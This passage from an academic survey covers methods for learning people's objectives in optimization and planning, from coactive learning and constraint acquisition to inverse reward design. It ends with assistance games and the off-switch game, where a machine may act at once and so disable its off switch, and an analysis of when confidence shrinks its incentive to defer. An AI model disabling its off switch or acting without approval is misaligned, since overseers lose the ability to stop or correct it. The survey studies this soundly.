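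Thirty people then answered up to 50 questions for each method and compared the learned explanations with the smallest ones on a new puzzle. After 10 questions, they picked the smallest explanation 52% of the time and MACHOP's 25% of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. After 30 questions, they picked MACHOP's explanation over the smallest one 70.7% of the time, and the Choice Perceptron's over the smallest one 44.8% of the time. After 50, the figures were 72.6% and 38.8%.

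This is better evidence than a simulation, though it covers only one kind of puzzle and measures which explanation people picked rather than which they understood better. The result after 10 questions shows that an objective learned from a few answers can be worse than a sensible default.

### Learning from corrections

A dispatcher who receives a poor schedule will often fix it, and coactive learning learns the objective from such corrections. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) assumes only that the correction is usually an improvement, not that it is the best solution. The solver proposes its best solution y, the person returns ȳ, and the preference perceptron adds Δ = φ(ȳ) − φ(y) to the weights.

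Suppose the manager's true w is 0.2, so A is worth 3.2, B 4.2 and C 5. The solver proposes A and the manager changes it to B. The change gains 1 of the 1.8 units available, or 56%. Shivaswamy and Joachims call this fraction α (a different α from the one above). If every correction gains at least that fraction, the average regret over T rounds is at most

2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T),

where R limits the size of the feature lists and ‖w\*‖ is the size of the true weights. Four times as many rounds halve the bound, and corrections that gain half as much double it. Corrections that fall short add a further term. No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, so this is a guarantee about long use rather than the first few schedules.

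A reanalysis of a study in which 16 students searched Google checked whether ordinary behaviour contains usable corrections. Human assessors judged that moving the results a student clicked to the top of the list improved the ranking in about 60% of cases and worsened it in about 10%. This held even when the study's researchers had reversed the order of the original results.

Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, extend the theory of coactive learning to problems where the solver can't find the optimum and the expert makes only small local improvements. The simple perceptron remained quite effective in their tests.

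Corrections take no extra effort from the person, but the solver can misinterpret the reasons for them. If the manager moves a nurse because the nurse is ill, the solver may give less weight to savings. Asking for the reason, as in *Coactive Critiquing*, can help.

### Learning from past decisions

Inverse optimization looks for objectives that would make someone's past decisions optimal. If the manager chose B from the three rosters, w is between 1/3 and 0.4. If the manager chose A, w could be anything from 0.4 to 1, and choosing A from the same three rosters every month for a year would not narrow the range.

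*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) proves the general version for linear problems. The best decision is almost always a corner of the feasible region, and each corner is optimal for a whole cone of objectives. For example, if a factory makes two products and runs both at full capacity, any pair of positive profits explains the decision. Repeated observations identify the decision more accurately by averaging out noise, but they can't rule out any objective in the cone.

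An objective whose weights are all zero makes every feasible solution optimal, so it fits any history of feasible decisions perfectly. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023) excludes it by requiring the weight vector to have length 1. Many weight vectors that fit the history usually remain, and several methods choose one near the centre of the cone they form. This choice is a convention and adds no evidence about the person.

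Decisions made under different circumstances do add evidence. Suppose a fourth roster with scores (13, 0) becomes available and the manager still chooses A. Then 1 + 11w is at least 13w, so w is at most 0.5, and the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.5. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) points out that, in general, each new environment can only narrow the set of compatible objectives. It also notes that the solver doesn't always need a single objective, because all the compatible ones may give the same answer to the current problem. When they don't, the solver can treat the whole set as its admissible objectives and apply minimax regret or ask a question.

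Real decisions are also noisy, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) models two kinds of noise separately. The manager may choose the best roster and then depart from it in practice, or may weigh savings differently from day to day and choose the best roster for that day's weights. Neither model covers a manager who copied last year's roster, in which case the past rosters reflect a habit and perhaps little about what the manager wants.

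### When the unknown is a hard constraint

Sometimes the person can recognize an unacceptable roster but can't state the rule it breaks. Constraint acquisition learns such rules from examples that the person classifies as acceptable or not. QuAcq, which Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition*, describe in its improved form, starts with a list of candidate constraints and works as follows:

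1. Build an example that satisfies every constraint learned so far but breaks at least one remaining candidate.
2. Ask whether it is acceptable. If so, delete every candidate it breaks.
3. If not, ask about smaller parts of the example to find the variables responsible, then ask further questions if several candidates on those variables could explain the problem. Add the right one to the learned constraints.
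4. Stop when no such example exists.

Suppose Ann and Bo must work different shifts and Cy can work any shift. The program starts with three candidate rules, one for each pair of workers, requiring that pair to work different shifts. It first proposes putting all three workers on the morning shift, and the manager rejects this. It then proposes the morning shift for Ann and Bo alone, and the manager rejects that too, which confirms the rule for Ann and Bo. The manager accepts two more examples, one in which Cy shares a shift with Ann and one in which Cy shares a shift with Bo, and this eliminates the other two candidates. The program needs four questions in all.

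The number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables if every question is about a complete solution, but it grows only polynomially if questions can be about parts of a solution. QuAcq, which asks about parts, still needed about 6,850 questions to learn the rules of Sudoku from 19,440 candidates.

*Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by starting from a few valid solutions. The program guesses rules that fit all of them, tests the guesses with questions, and then learns whatever is missing. The paper gives two different totals for some problems.

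| Problem | Questions with 5 example solutions | Questions with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 808 or 858 | 202 |
| Nurse rostering | 275 or 423 | 75 |
| Exam timetabling | 172 | 55 |

Testing the guesses matters because a pattern in a small set of examples can be a coincidence. If a part-time nurse happens to work every weekend in all five rosters, the program may infer that this is a rule. Without the testing step, the learned nurse-rostering model rejected at least two thirds of the valid rosters.

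Hundreds of questions are still a lot for a person to answer. Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (*Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples*, 2026) point out that people can't reliably answer thousands, and that one wrong answer can make methods like QuAcq fail. They train a neural network to answer instead, and pair it with an algorithm that tests the candidates one by one, so a wrong answer does only local damage. But the network needs labelled examples. One version uses 10,000 per problem, and another assumes partial knowledge of the constraints. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) observes that research on noisy examples still lacks a clearly defined realistic use case.

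### Preferences that form during the questions

All these methods assume that the person has a stable objective to discover. Campigotto and colleagues doubt that people can define their preferences in advance, and argue that people may work out their objectives only when candidate solutions show them what is possible. This is plausible, but they offer it as motivation for their method and don't test it.

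When a person's late answer contradicts an early one, the reason may be that they now understand the options better, not that they made a mistake. In that case the late answer should count for more, and refitting the weights to all the answers equally, as Defresne and colleagues do, would give the early ones too much influence. A solver could check for this by repeating a few early questions near the end. If the answers shifted mostly in one direction, that would suggest a change of mind, since random slips should go in both directions.

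The Sudoku study, however, provides a little indirect evidence that preferences are stable, as Foschini and colleagues assume. MACHOP's share of choices barely changed between 30 and 50 questions, which suggests that people's preferences didn't shift much over that period. But choosing between Sudoku explanations matters little, and a manager seeing the real consequences of a promise to staff for the first time may have more to reconsider.

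## Classical planning with unknown goals and preferences

The person who sets a classical planner's goal may not say which of many acceptable plans they prefer, may ask for more than is possible, or may leave something out. The planner can return several plans, show which goals conflict, or infer what the person probably meant.

### Returning a few different plans

In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) study what to do when the planner has no information about someone's preferences. They suggest offering a small set of varied plans, in the hope that one is close to what the person wants. The set has to be small because finding even one plan can take a long time and people may not be able to inspect many.

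They propose three ways to measure how different two plans are. If A(p) is the set of actions in plan p, the action distance between p and q is

δ(p, q) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|.

This distance is 0 if the plans have the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. The causal-link distance applies the same formula to the plans' causal links. A causal link connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action, or the goal, that requires that fact. The state distance applies the formula to the facts that are true after each step and averages the results over the steps.

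Suppose a van delivers parcel X and then parcel Y, and the planner's states record only which parcels have arrived. Here is how far two other plans are from this one:

| Other plan | Action distance | Causal-link distance | State distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van delivers Y, then X | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A courier delivers X, then Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A customer who urgently needs X cares about the order of delivery, and changing that order affects only the state distance. The person paying for the courier cares about a difference that the state distance does not measure.

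The planner then searches for k plans that are all at least a distance d from one another. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on six logistics problems. Adding one plan at a time, each far enough from all the earlier ones, worked better than searching for the whole set at once. Compared with a planner that made random choices, it also produced sets that were about four times as diverse in actions, seven times in states and three times in causal links. On the hardest problem, it took about three to four minutes per plan, while the random planner took 102 minutes.

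The method assumes that people are less likely to be indifferent between plans that look different. This can easily be false. If the courier in the example were a second, identical van, the action distance would still be 1. A plan can also look different because it contains needless actions. Nguyen and colleagues found pairs in which one plan had many more actions than the other, and added a constraint to prevent this. *Polyscene* (2026) gives a problem definition that excludes wasteful plans by limiting each plan's cost.

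In behaviour planning, a newer approach, the user names the features that should vary. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Cities to Games*, divide each feature into a few values and treat each combination of values as a "behaviour". The planner finds a plan, forbids its behaviour, and searches again until it has enough plans or no new behaviours remain. In one case study, it produces land-use plans for the town of St Andrews with different scores for sustainability and diversity of use. The features also make it easy to tell the user how two plans differ, which *Behaviour Planning* (2024) describes as a challenge for earlier methods. The case studies demonstrate the approach but don't test whether users find a plan they like.

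### Choosing the set when the features are known

If the planner knows which features matter but not their weights, it can choose the set by its expected value to the person. Nguyen and colleagues do this with a measure called Integrated Convex Preference, or ICP. Suppose the person wants a plan that is quick and cheap, and let V(p, w) be the overall cost of plan p with weight w on time and 1 − w on cost. For a set of plans P and a probability density h(w),

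ICP(P) = ∫ h(w) × (the smallest V(p, w) of any p in P) dw.

This is the expected overall cost if the person picks the best plan in the set, so lower is better. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with seven plans.

| Plan | Time | Cost | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | w is above 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | never |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | w is between 0.67 and 0.77 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | never |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | never |
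| 6 | 11 | 14 | never |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | w is below 0.67 |

With w uniform between 0 and 1, the best single plan is plan 7, with an ICP of 8.5. The best pair is plans 1 and 7, with an ICP of 7.36. Adding plan 3 lowers this only to 7.32, and adding any of the others doesn't lower it at all, so a person who sees only plans 1 and 7 loses very little. ICP measures the value of a set in the same way that Viappiani and Boutilier measure the value of a shortlist, so by their theorem the best set of k plans is also the best single question that offers k plans.

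The simplest way to build a set is to draw several values of w and find the best plan for each. This can produce the same plan many times, since plan 7 is best for two thirds of the range. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a hybrid method, which draws three values of w and then searches for more plans that lower the ICP of the whole set.

They tested both methods on 60 problems, with up to ten plans and ten minutes for each. They compared them with a planner that looked for varied plans without using the two features. With w uniform, simple sampling gave a better ICP than this planner on 56 problems, and the hybrid did so on 57. The hybrid beat simple sampling on 37. On many of the large problems where the hybrid lost, finding the first three plans had used up most of the time.

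The test involved no people, and it favours the new methods because they directly optimise the measure used to score them. Even so, a planner told only that time and money matter can produce a better set of plans than one designed only to make its plans differ from each other.

### Showing which goals conflict

Sometimes no plan achieves everything the person asked for. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) describes this as a common problem at NASA, where scientists want more observations from a telescope or a Mars rover than time and resources allow. Planners at the time were designed to achieve every goal and failed if they couldn't.

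In oversubscription planning, a person specifies hard goals, which every plan must achieve, and soft goals, which are optional. The total cost of the actions is limited. The standard version gives each soft goal a utility, and the planner maximizes total utility. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) omits the utilities because it assumes people's preferences over the soft goals are hard to elicit. The planner instead shows which goals conflict, and the person decides what to give up.

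Two definitions make this precise:

- A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, although leaving out any one of them makes the rest achievable. It represents a single conflict.
- A minimal correction set is a group of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable, and which contains no goal that could have stayed.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so they form the only minimal unsolvable subset. The two minimal correction sets are dinner alone and the match alone. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to skip the match.

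If the match also clashed with shopping, there would be two conflicts. The parent could then resolve both by giving up the match, or by giving up shopping and dinner. In general, a correction set must contain at least one goal from every conflict, and no goal that could be removed without leaving a conflict unresolved.

Each correction set leaves a largest possible group of achievable goals. If every goal has positive utility and the total utility is the sum over the goals achieved, any of these groups could be optimal. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) recommends returning a plan for every such group, but there may be far too many for a person to compare.

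In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (2020), Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues introduced the alternative of answering questions about a particular plan. The person chooses some goals, looks at a plan that achieves them, asks why it leaves out another goal, learns what they would have to give up to include it, and then chooses again. This fits Smith's view in *Planning as an Iterative Process* (2012) that planning starts before people have settled their goals. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) similarly criticizes recent AI planning tools for often assuming that users can state stable goals at the start.

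### Testing conflict explanations with people

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested whether such explanations help. They ran three planning tasks with 100 people each, half of whom could ask why a plan left out a goal. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total.

| Task | Conflicts | Did people with explanations score higher? |
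|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon | 25 | Yes, throughout |
| Delivering packages | 37 | Yes, from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 102 | No significant difference |

The explanations made no clear difference in the task with the most conflicts. Participants who had used the tool before did better on that task, so practice may matter when there are many conflicts.

Fouilhé and colleagues then compared two ways of delivering the explanations. They recruited 131 people online and gave them a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets. Sixty-five people chose questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates. The other 66 typed their own questions or picked from suggestions. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated their questions into formal queries and put the answers into ordinary language. For both groups, a conventional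 planner had computed the conflicts in advance. Participants had 15 minutes and could see the points for each goal, but neither the planner nor the language model had this information.

| Measure | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of a possible 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 min | 14.0 min |
| Questions per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

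The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but people using the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. They asked half as many questions, but one question could cover many goals ("Can I enforce any other goals?"), so their questions amounted to 41.7 formal queries per person.

People in the language-model group who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such pattern in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversational interface helps those who use it most. More capable or motivated people may also have both asked more and scored higher, but that would probably have produced some correlation in the template group too.

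The language model translated 91 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly. The researchers did not check whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate, and they disabled the part that translates new goals into formal ones. The study therefore shows that people like asking about conflicts in ordinary language, but not that doing so leads them to better plans.

Participants in both groups also fell well short of the best score. The best selection gives up six goals, including a drink with friends, which is one of the five most valuable, so anyone who began by securing the most valuable goals would have missed it. A planner given the points could have found this selection itself. The researchers hid the points because they stand for preferences that real people may be unable to put into numbers. When people can supply even rough numbers, it makes sense for the planner to use them.

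### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Conflict explanations rely on the goals as stated. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) consider a person who states only part of the goal because they misunderstand what the planner can do or how it will behave. In their example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The shortest plan uses the nearest tea leaves, which are low quality. The person wanted good tea but didn't think to say so.

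Asking "Is that all you want?" doesn't help, because people leave out things they can't imagine being otherwise, such as that tea should contain water. But suppose the person also suggests a plan, which is to fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't follow this plan because it can't climb ladders, but the plan still contains information about the goal.

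The method works as follows:

1. Simulate the suggested plan in the person's model of the robot, in which it can climb. The resulting state is what the person expects. The true goal must include the stated goal and be part of this state.
2. Look for a plan, in the robot's real model, that achieves everything in the expected state. If there is one, use it without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, ask about one fact at a time, such as "Does it matter that I use the ladder?"
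4. Stop with a plan as soon as one achieves the stated goal, every fact the person has confirmed and every fact not yet asked about. Stop without one if the stated goal and the confirmed facts are impossible together.

To decide what to ask first, the planner estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the true goal:

P(f) ∝ e^(−β|C − C_f|).

Here C is the length of the suggested plan, and C_f is the length of the shortest plan, in the person's model, that achieves both the stated goal and f. If C_f is close to C, wanting f would explain why the person suggested such a long plan. The number β, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how strongly the planner assumes that people avoid unnecessary steps.

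The suggested plan has five actions. If making tea with the nearest leaves takes two, the formula gives these relative weights:

| Fact | Shortest plan in the person's model | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| The tea is made from good leaves | 5 | 1 |
| The robot has used the ladder | 5 | 1 |
| The ladder is by the cupboard | 4 | 0.37 |
| The tea is made with water | 2 | 0.05 |

Water gets a low weight even though the person certainly wants it. This does no harm, because the planner keeps every fact in its plan unless the person says it doesn't matter.

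The planner also favours questions that could settle whether the true goal is achievable. Using the ladder is the only impossible fact here, so a "yes" to a question about it would end the search, and a "no" would leave a state that the robot can reach another way. In ten runs of this example, the planner still asked 4.2 questions on average and up to 8. If there were eight facts to ask about, a random order would have needed 4.5 questions on average.

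Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one fact from each goal and randomly deleted some preconditions and effects of actions to create the person's mistaken model. On 13 problems, the planner needed no questions because it could achieve the whole expected state. Savings varied on the other 12. In one Mars rover problem, it asked about 29 of 55 facts on average, but in the block-stacking problems it asked about nearly every fact.

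Avoiding questions in this way can lead to wasted work. A robot that could carry the ladder but not climb it would put it by the cupboard unless it had asked whether that mattered. The method also makes the strong assumption that the planner knows the person's mistaken model. If the robot doesn't know that the person expects to find good leaves in the cupboard, its simulation may leave them out, in which case the guarantee fails. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. *BASIS* (2026) tests the related ability of language models to infer a user's mistaken belief from the request and the models' own observations.

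### Which approach to use

| Approach | What the planner needs | What the person does | When it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few varied plans | Ideally, the features that matter | Compares complete plans | The goal is clear and many plans achieve it |
| Goal conflicts | A full list of goals | Decides what to give up, often over several rounds | The goals are clear but can't all be achieved |
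| Goal alignment | A suggested plan and the person's model of the planner | Answers yes-or-no questions | The stated goal is incomplete and the person can describe how to achieve it |

Showing varied plans makes the person's workload most predictable, because the planner decides how many to show. The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. If someone has 19 equally long tasks and time for only nine, every group of ten tasks is a conflict, for a total of 92,378. There can be many correction sets even when there are few conflicts. Ten separate pairs of clashing goals produce only ten conflicts but 1,024 correction sets, because the person can drop either goal from each pair.

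*RADAR-X* (2020) deals with a similar problem, in which a person proposes actions for a plan and some of them can't go together. In its first method, the person sees the conflicts and removes an action from each. In the second, they see the largest groups of actions that are possible together and choose one. This may be simpler, but the list of groups isn't necessarily shorter than the list of conflicts, because there is one group for every correction set. Fouilhé and colleagues' task would have had 313 groups, compared with 224 conflicts.

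Answering about one goal at a time is easier, and both user studies did this. Fouilhé and colleagues note that a single conflict or correction set is enough to answer a question, so the planner can choose which to show. Preferably, it should suggest giving up goals the person cares little about, which again requires some knowledge of their preferences. A planner with rough estimates of the goals' utilities could choose a few correction sets the way ICP chooses plans.

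The approaches also work together. Goal alignment ends without a plan if the person confirms that they want something impossible. By then the planner has a fuller description of the true goal than the person first gave, and it can show which parts conflict. If several plans achieve the parts the person decides to keep, the planner can offer a few that differ in time and cost.

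## Planning with uncertain rewards, and asking for approval

When actions can fail, a planner has to return a policy, which picks an action in each state. The unknown part of the objective is the reward for each action in each state. The planner can look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, treat the rewards someone wrote down as evidence about what they meant, or propose a plan and wait for approval. Work on approval also tests Russell's claim that a machine has reason to defer to people if it is uncertain about its objective.

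### Minimax regret for policies

In a multi-day version of the worn-machine example from the first section, the planner each day either services the machine, which earns 3 for certain, or runs it, which earns 10 but breaks it with probability 0.2. After a breakdown, the machine spends the next day under repair, at a cost c of between 30 and 50. Each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. A policy of always running the machine gives 8.47 discounted days of running and 1.53 of repair, so its value is 84.7 − 1.53c. Servicing the machine every day is worth 30.

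These discounted counts are visit frequencies. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use them because the value of any policy is

Σ f(s, a) r(s, a),

where f(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for doing so. Value is therefore linear in the unknown rewards, just as a roster's utility was linear in the weights.

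Always running the machine is worth 39 if c is 30 and 8.5 if c is 50. The maximum regret is therefore 21.5 for always running and 9 for always servicing. A planner can do better by choosing at random. If it picks "always run" with probability 0.29 and "always service" otherwise, its expected regret is at most 6.3, whatever c is.

The possible visit frequencies obey linear equations, because visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Constraint generation therefore works as before, except that a witness is now a rival policy paired with a reward function. Finding the witnesses takes nearly all the computing time, because each search needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. When Regan and Boutilier let these variables take fractional values, the minimax regret they computed was off by well under 10% on average.

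The usual method for Markov decision processes, which works backwards one step at a time, doesn't carry over directly because it would let a breakdown cost 30 on Monday and 50 on Tuesday. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. One of the main steps is listing every policy that is optimal for some admissible reward function, and their algorithm speeds this up by orders of magnitude.

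Regan and Boutilier also tested which questions to ask, using simulated users who said whether a reward was above the midpoint of its interval. Their version of the current-solution strategy multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often the current policy or its witness visits that state and action, then selects the reward with the largest product for the next question. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the intervals still had 68% of their original total width. Another strategy, which always halved the widest interval, cut the total width to 16% but reduced regret more slowly.

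They then applied the strategy to dividing computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 unknown rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the rewards. When they chose policies by maximin instead, the questions covered 68%. After the first few questions, the minimax-regret policies even had better guaranteed values than the maximin ones.

In the server problem, each answer comes from a simulation, which makes 200 questions more acceptable. People may also find questions about rewards confusing. Regan and Boutilier warn that someone can mistake the immediate reward for the long-term value. An owner who is asked what a day of servicing is worth might include the benefit of avoiding a breakdown, and the planner would then count that benefit twice.

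In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) allow both the transition probabilities and the costs to be uncertain. They break regret down by step. The regret from a state is the loss from taking the next action instead of the best one, plus the expected regret from the state that follows. This makes step-by-step planning exact if the uncertainty about each action in each state is independent of the rest.

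Preferences are rarely independent in this way, since c is the same after every breakdown. For such cases, Rigter and colleagues let the worst-case costs and probabilities change only every n steps. Increasing n gives a tighter bound on regret but makes the computation take longer. In tests on medical treatment, disaster rescue and underwater navigation, increasing n generally led to policies with lower maximum regret.

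### Treating the written reward as evidence

A person who writes a reward function usually has certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the planner should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants and interpret it in light of those situations. In the paper's example, a robot's designer expects only grass, dirt paths and a target. The reward function makes the robot hurry to the target and keep off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which the designer never considered.

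The method assumes that the designer probably chose a reward function that works well in the expected environment. If w is the true list of weights and w̃ the written one, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ e^(β w·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average list of features that results from optimizing w̃ in that environment, and β sets how good a designer the person is. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over w. Since the expected environment has no lava, every weight on lava fits the written reward equally well, and the planner stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

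Suppose a short route takes 4 steps and crosses one patch of lava, while a long route takes 10 steps and avoids it. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20. A planner that maximizes expected reward plans as if lava had its mean weight, 0, so it takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case, in which the short route is worth −24 and the long one −10, so their planner takes the long route.

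In simulations, a robot using inverse reward design avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no "lava" feature and worked from 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each patch as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer the rewards from the labels, which are not a linear function of the measurements.

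A robot that plans for the worst case would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be needed. Adding a constant to a feature may also change which route has the better worst case, so the robot's choice can depend on what counts as zero. They got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average features in the expected environment.

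The idea also applies to schedulers. If a manager tuned the weights on last summer's orders, and none of those orders involved hazardous goods, the weights are no guide to scheduling hazardous goods. But the method can only work if the possible reward functions include something close to the true one. It also relies on a simple model of how designers make mistakes, which the paper did not test with people.

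### Asking which side effects are acceptable

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a planner that is uncertain about which features of the world it may change, rather than about rewards. It is given some features that it may change and others that it must not, and it leaves the rest alone until the user permits changing them.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. It could cross a clean carpet, or it could open a door and either move one of two boxes or walk around them. Suppose the routes have these lengths:

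| Route | What it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 6 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1, door | 8 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2, door | 9 |
| Around both boxes | Door | 12 |
| The long way | Nothing | 16 |

The building has another box and another door, but the robot never needs to ask about them, because the best route does not affect them, whatever the user permits. To find the features worth asking about, the algorithm first finds the best policy assuming that it may change every unknown feature. It then forbids changes to different combinations of the features that this policy affects and finds the best policy again, repeating until no new features appear.

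If the robot can ask about only two features, it should choose the carpet and the door. The worst case is that the user forbids crossing the carpet but would allow the robot to open the door and move box 1. The robot then takes 12 steps, whereas asking about the door and box 1 would have let it take 8, so the regret is 4. The max regret is 8 for asking about the carpet and box 1, and 10 for asking about the door and box 1.

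Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found a minimax-regret question and was much faster than checking every possible question. A simple greedy method did nearly as well for questions about one or two features but did worse when there were more combinations to choose from. Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), addresses the case where no policy is known to be safe. The aim is to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe policy or proving that none exists.

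As with the rosters, the planner does not protect features missing from its model, so the robot may scratch the floor even on the route that changes none of the modeled features.

### When the person misunderstands the machine

A written reward can also go wrong because the person is mistaken about what the machine's actions do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. Someone who has mixed up the switches will reward the machine for pressing the wrong one. They would reject a reward for pressing the right one, even though it would produce the outcome they want, because they believe that switch leads to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single reward function that is right in both the person's model and the machine's. This would rule out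 inverse reward design, which looks for such a function.

The example only works if the reward is for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe end state is right in both models, whichever switch leads there. So where possible, it is better to reward outcomes than the actions expected to produce them. The problem is still realistic, because people often build their own solution strategies into the rewards they write.

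Their remedy, like their earlier work on goal alignment, is to infer what the person expected to happen:

1. Find the policies that are optimal for the written reward in the person's model of the machine.
2. List the states that none of these policies visits, which the person may want the machine to avoid, and the states that all of them visit, which the person may want it to reach.
3. Look for a policy in the machine's real model that avoids every state on one list and reaches every state on the other.
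4. If there isn't one, ask about the states that get in the way, and try again.

On grids of up to 144 cells, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. Zhang and colleagues' method solved none of these problems within 30 minutes, because it had to compute too many policies when every feature was unknown. A modified version of inverse reward design produced policies that broke between 0.9 and 6 of the person's expectations on average.

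However, the comparison with inverse reward design isn't a fair test. Mechergui and Sreedharan replaced that method's distribution over rewards with fixed values, and it could not ask questions. Their own method could question a user who always answered correctly. Like goal alignment, it also had full access to that user's mistaken model.

### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine can ask a question or wait, just as it can take any other action, and doing so is worthwhile if it leads to more reward. The person can also choose actions partly to show the machine what they want. The idea dates from papers in 2014 and 2016, which called it "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

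Most studies of assistance games have been small. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies had around ten or fewer possible values for the unknown part of the reward, and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes the 2025 paper's algorithm as effective in practice, but adds that designing learning algorithms that provably play these games optimally was still an open problem. Finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even though both players want the same thing. The 2026 paper proposes learning methods for one subclass, communication games.

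*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a much simpler case, in which a machine can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. Carrying out the plan at once also represents disabling the off switch, since the person has no say either way.

Suppose a plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average. If the machine waits for approval and the person never makes mistakes, the person allows the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The gain of 4.5 equals the expected loss from bad plans, 0.3 × 15, which waiting avoids.

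Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the machine's other options. Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The benefit of waiting is the value of asking a question, where the person's decision is the answer.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

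0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 15 × e = 7 − 11.5e.

This is more than 2.5 as long as e is below about 0.39. With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 5.85, so it is worthwhile if the delay reduces that value by less than 3.35.

The value of waiting for a manager's approval depends on the kind of mistakes the manager makes as well as the number. A manager who approves everything is wrong about 30% of these plans, and waiting is worth 2.5, the same as acting at once. A manager who is wrong about 30% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones makes just as many mistakes, but waiting is worth 3.55. If the manager stops every bad plan and 40% of the good ones, they are wrong about 28% of plans, and waiting is worth 4.2.

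### Whether uncertainty makes a machine accept correction

The off-switch game gives a machine an incentive to wait for approval, but the incentive shrinks as the machine becomes more confident in the plan. With the same payoffs:

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
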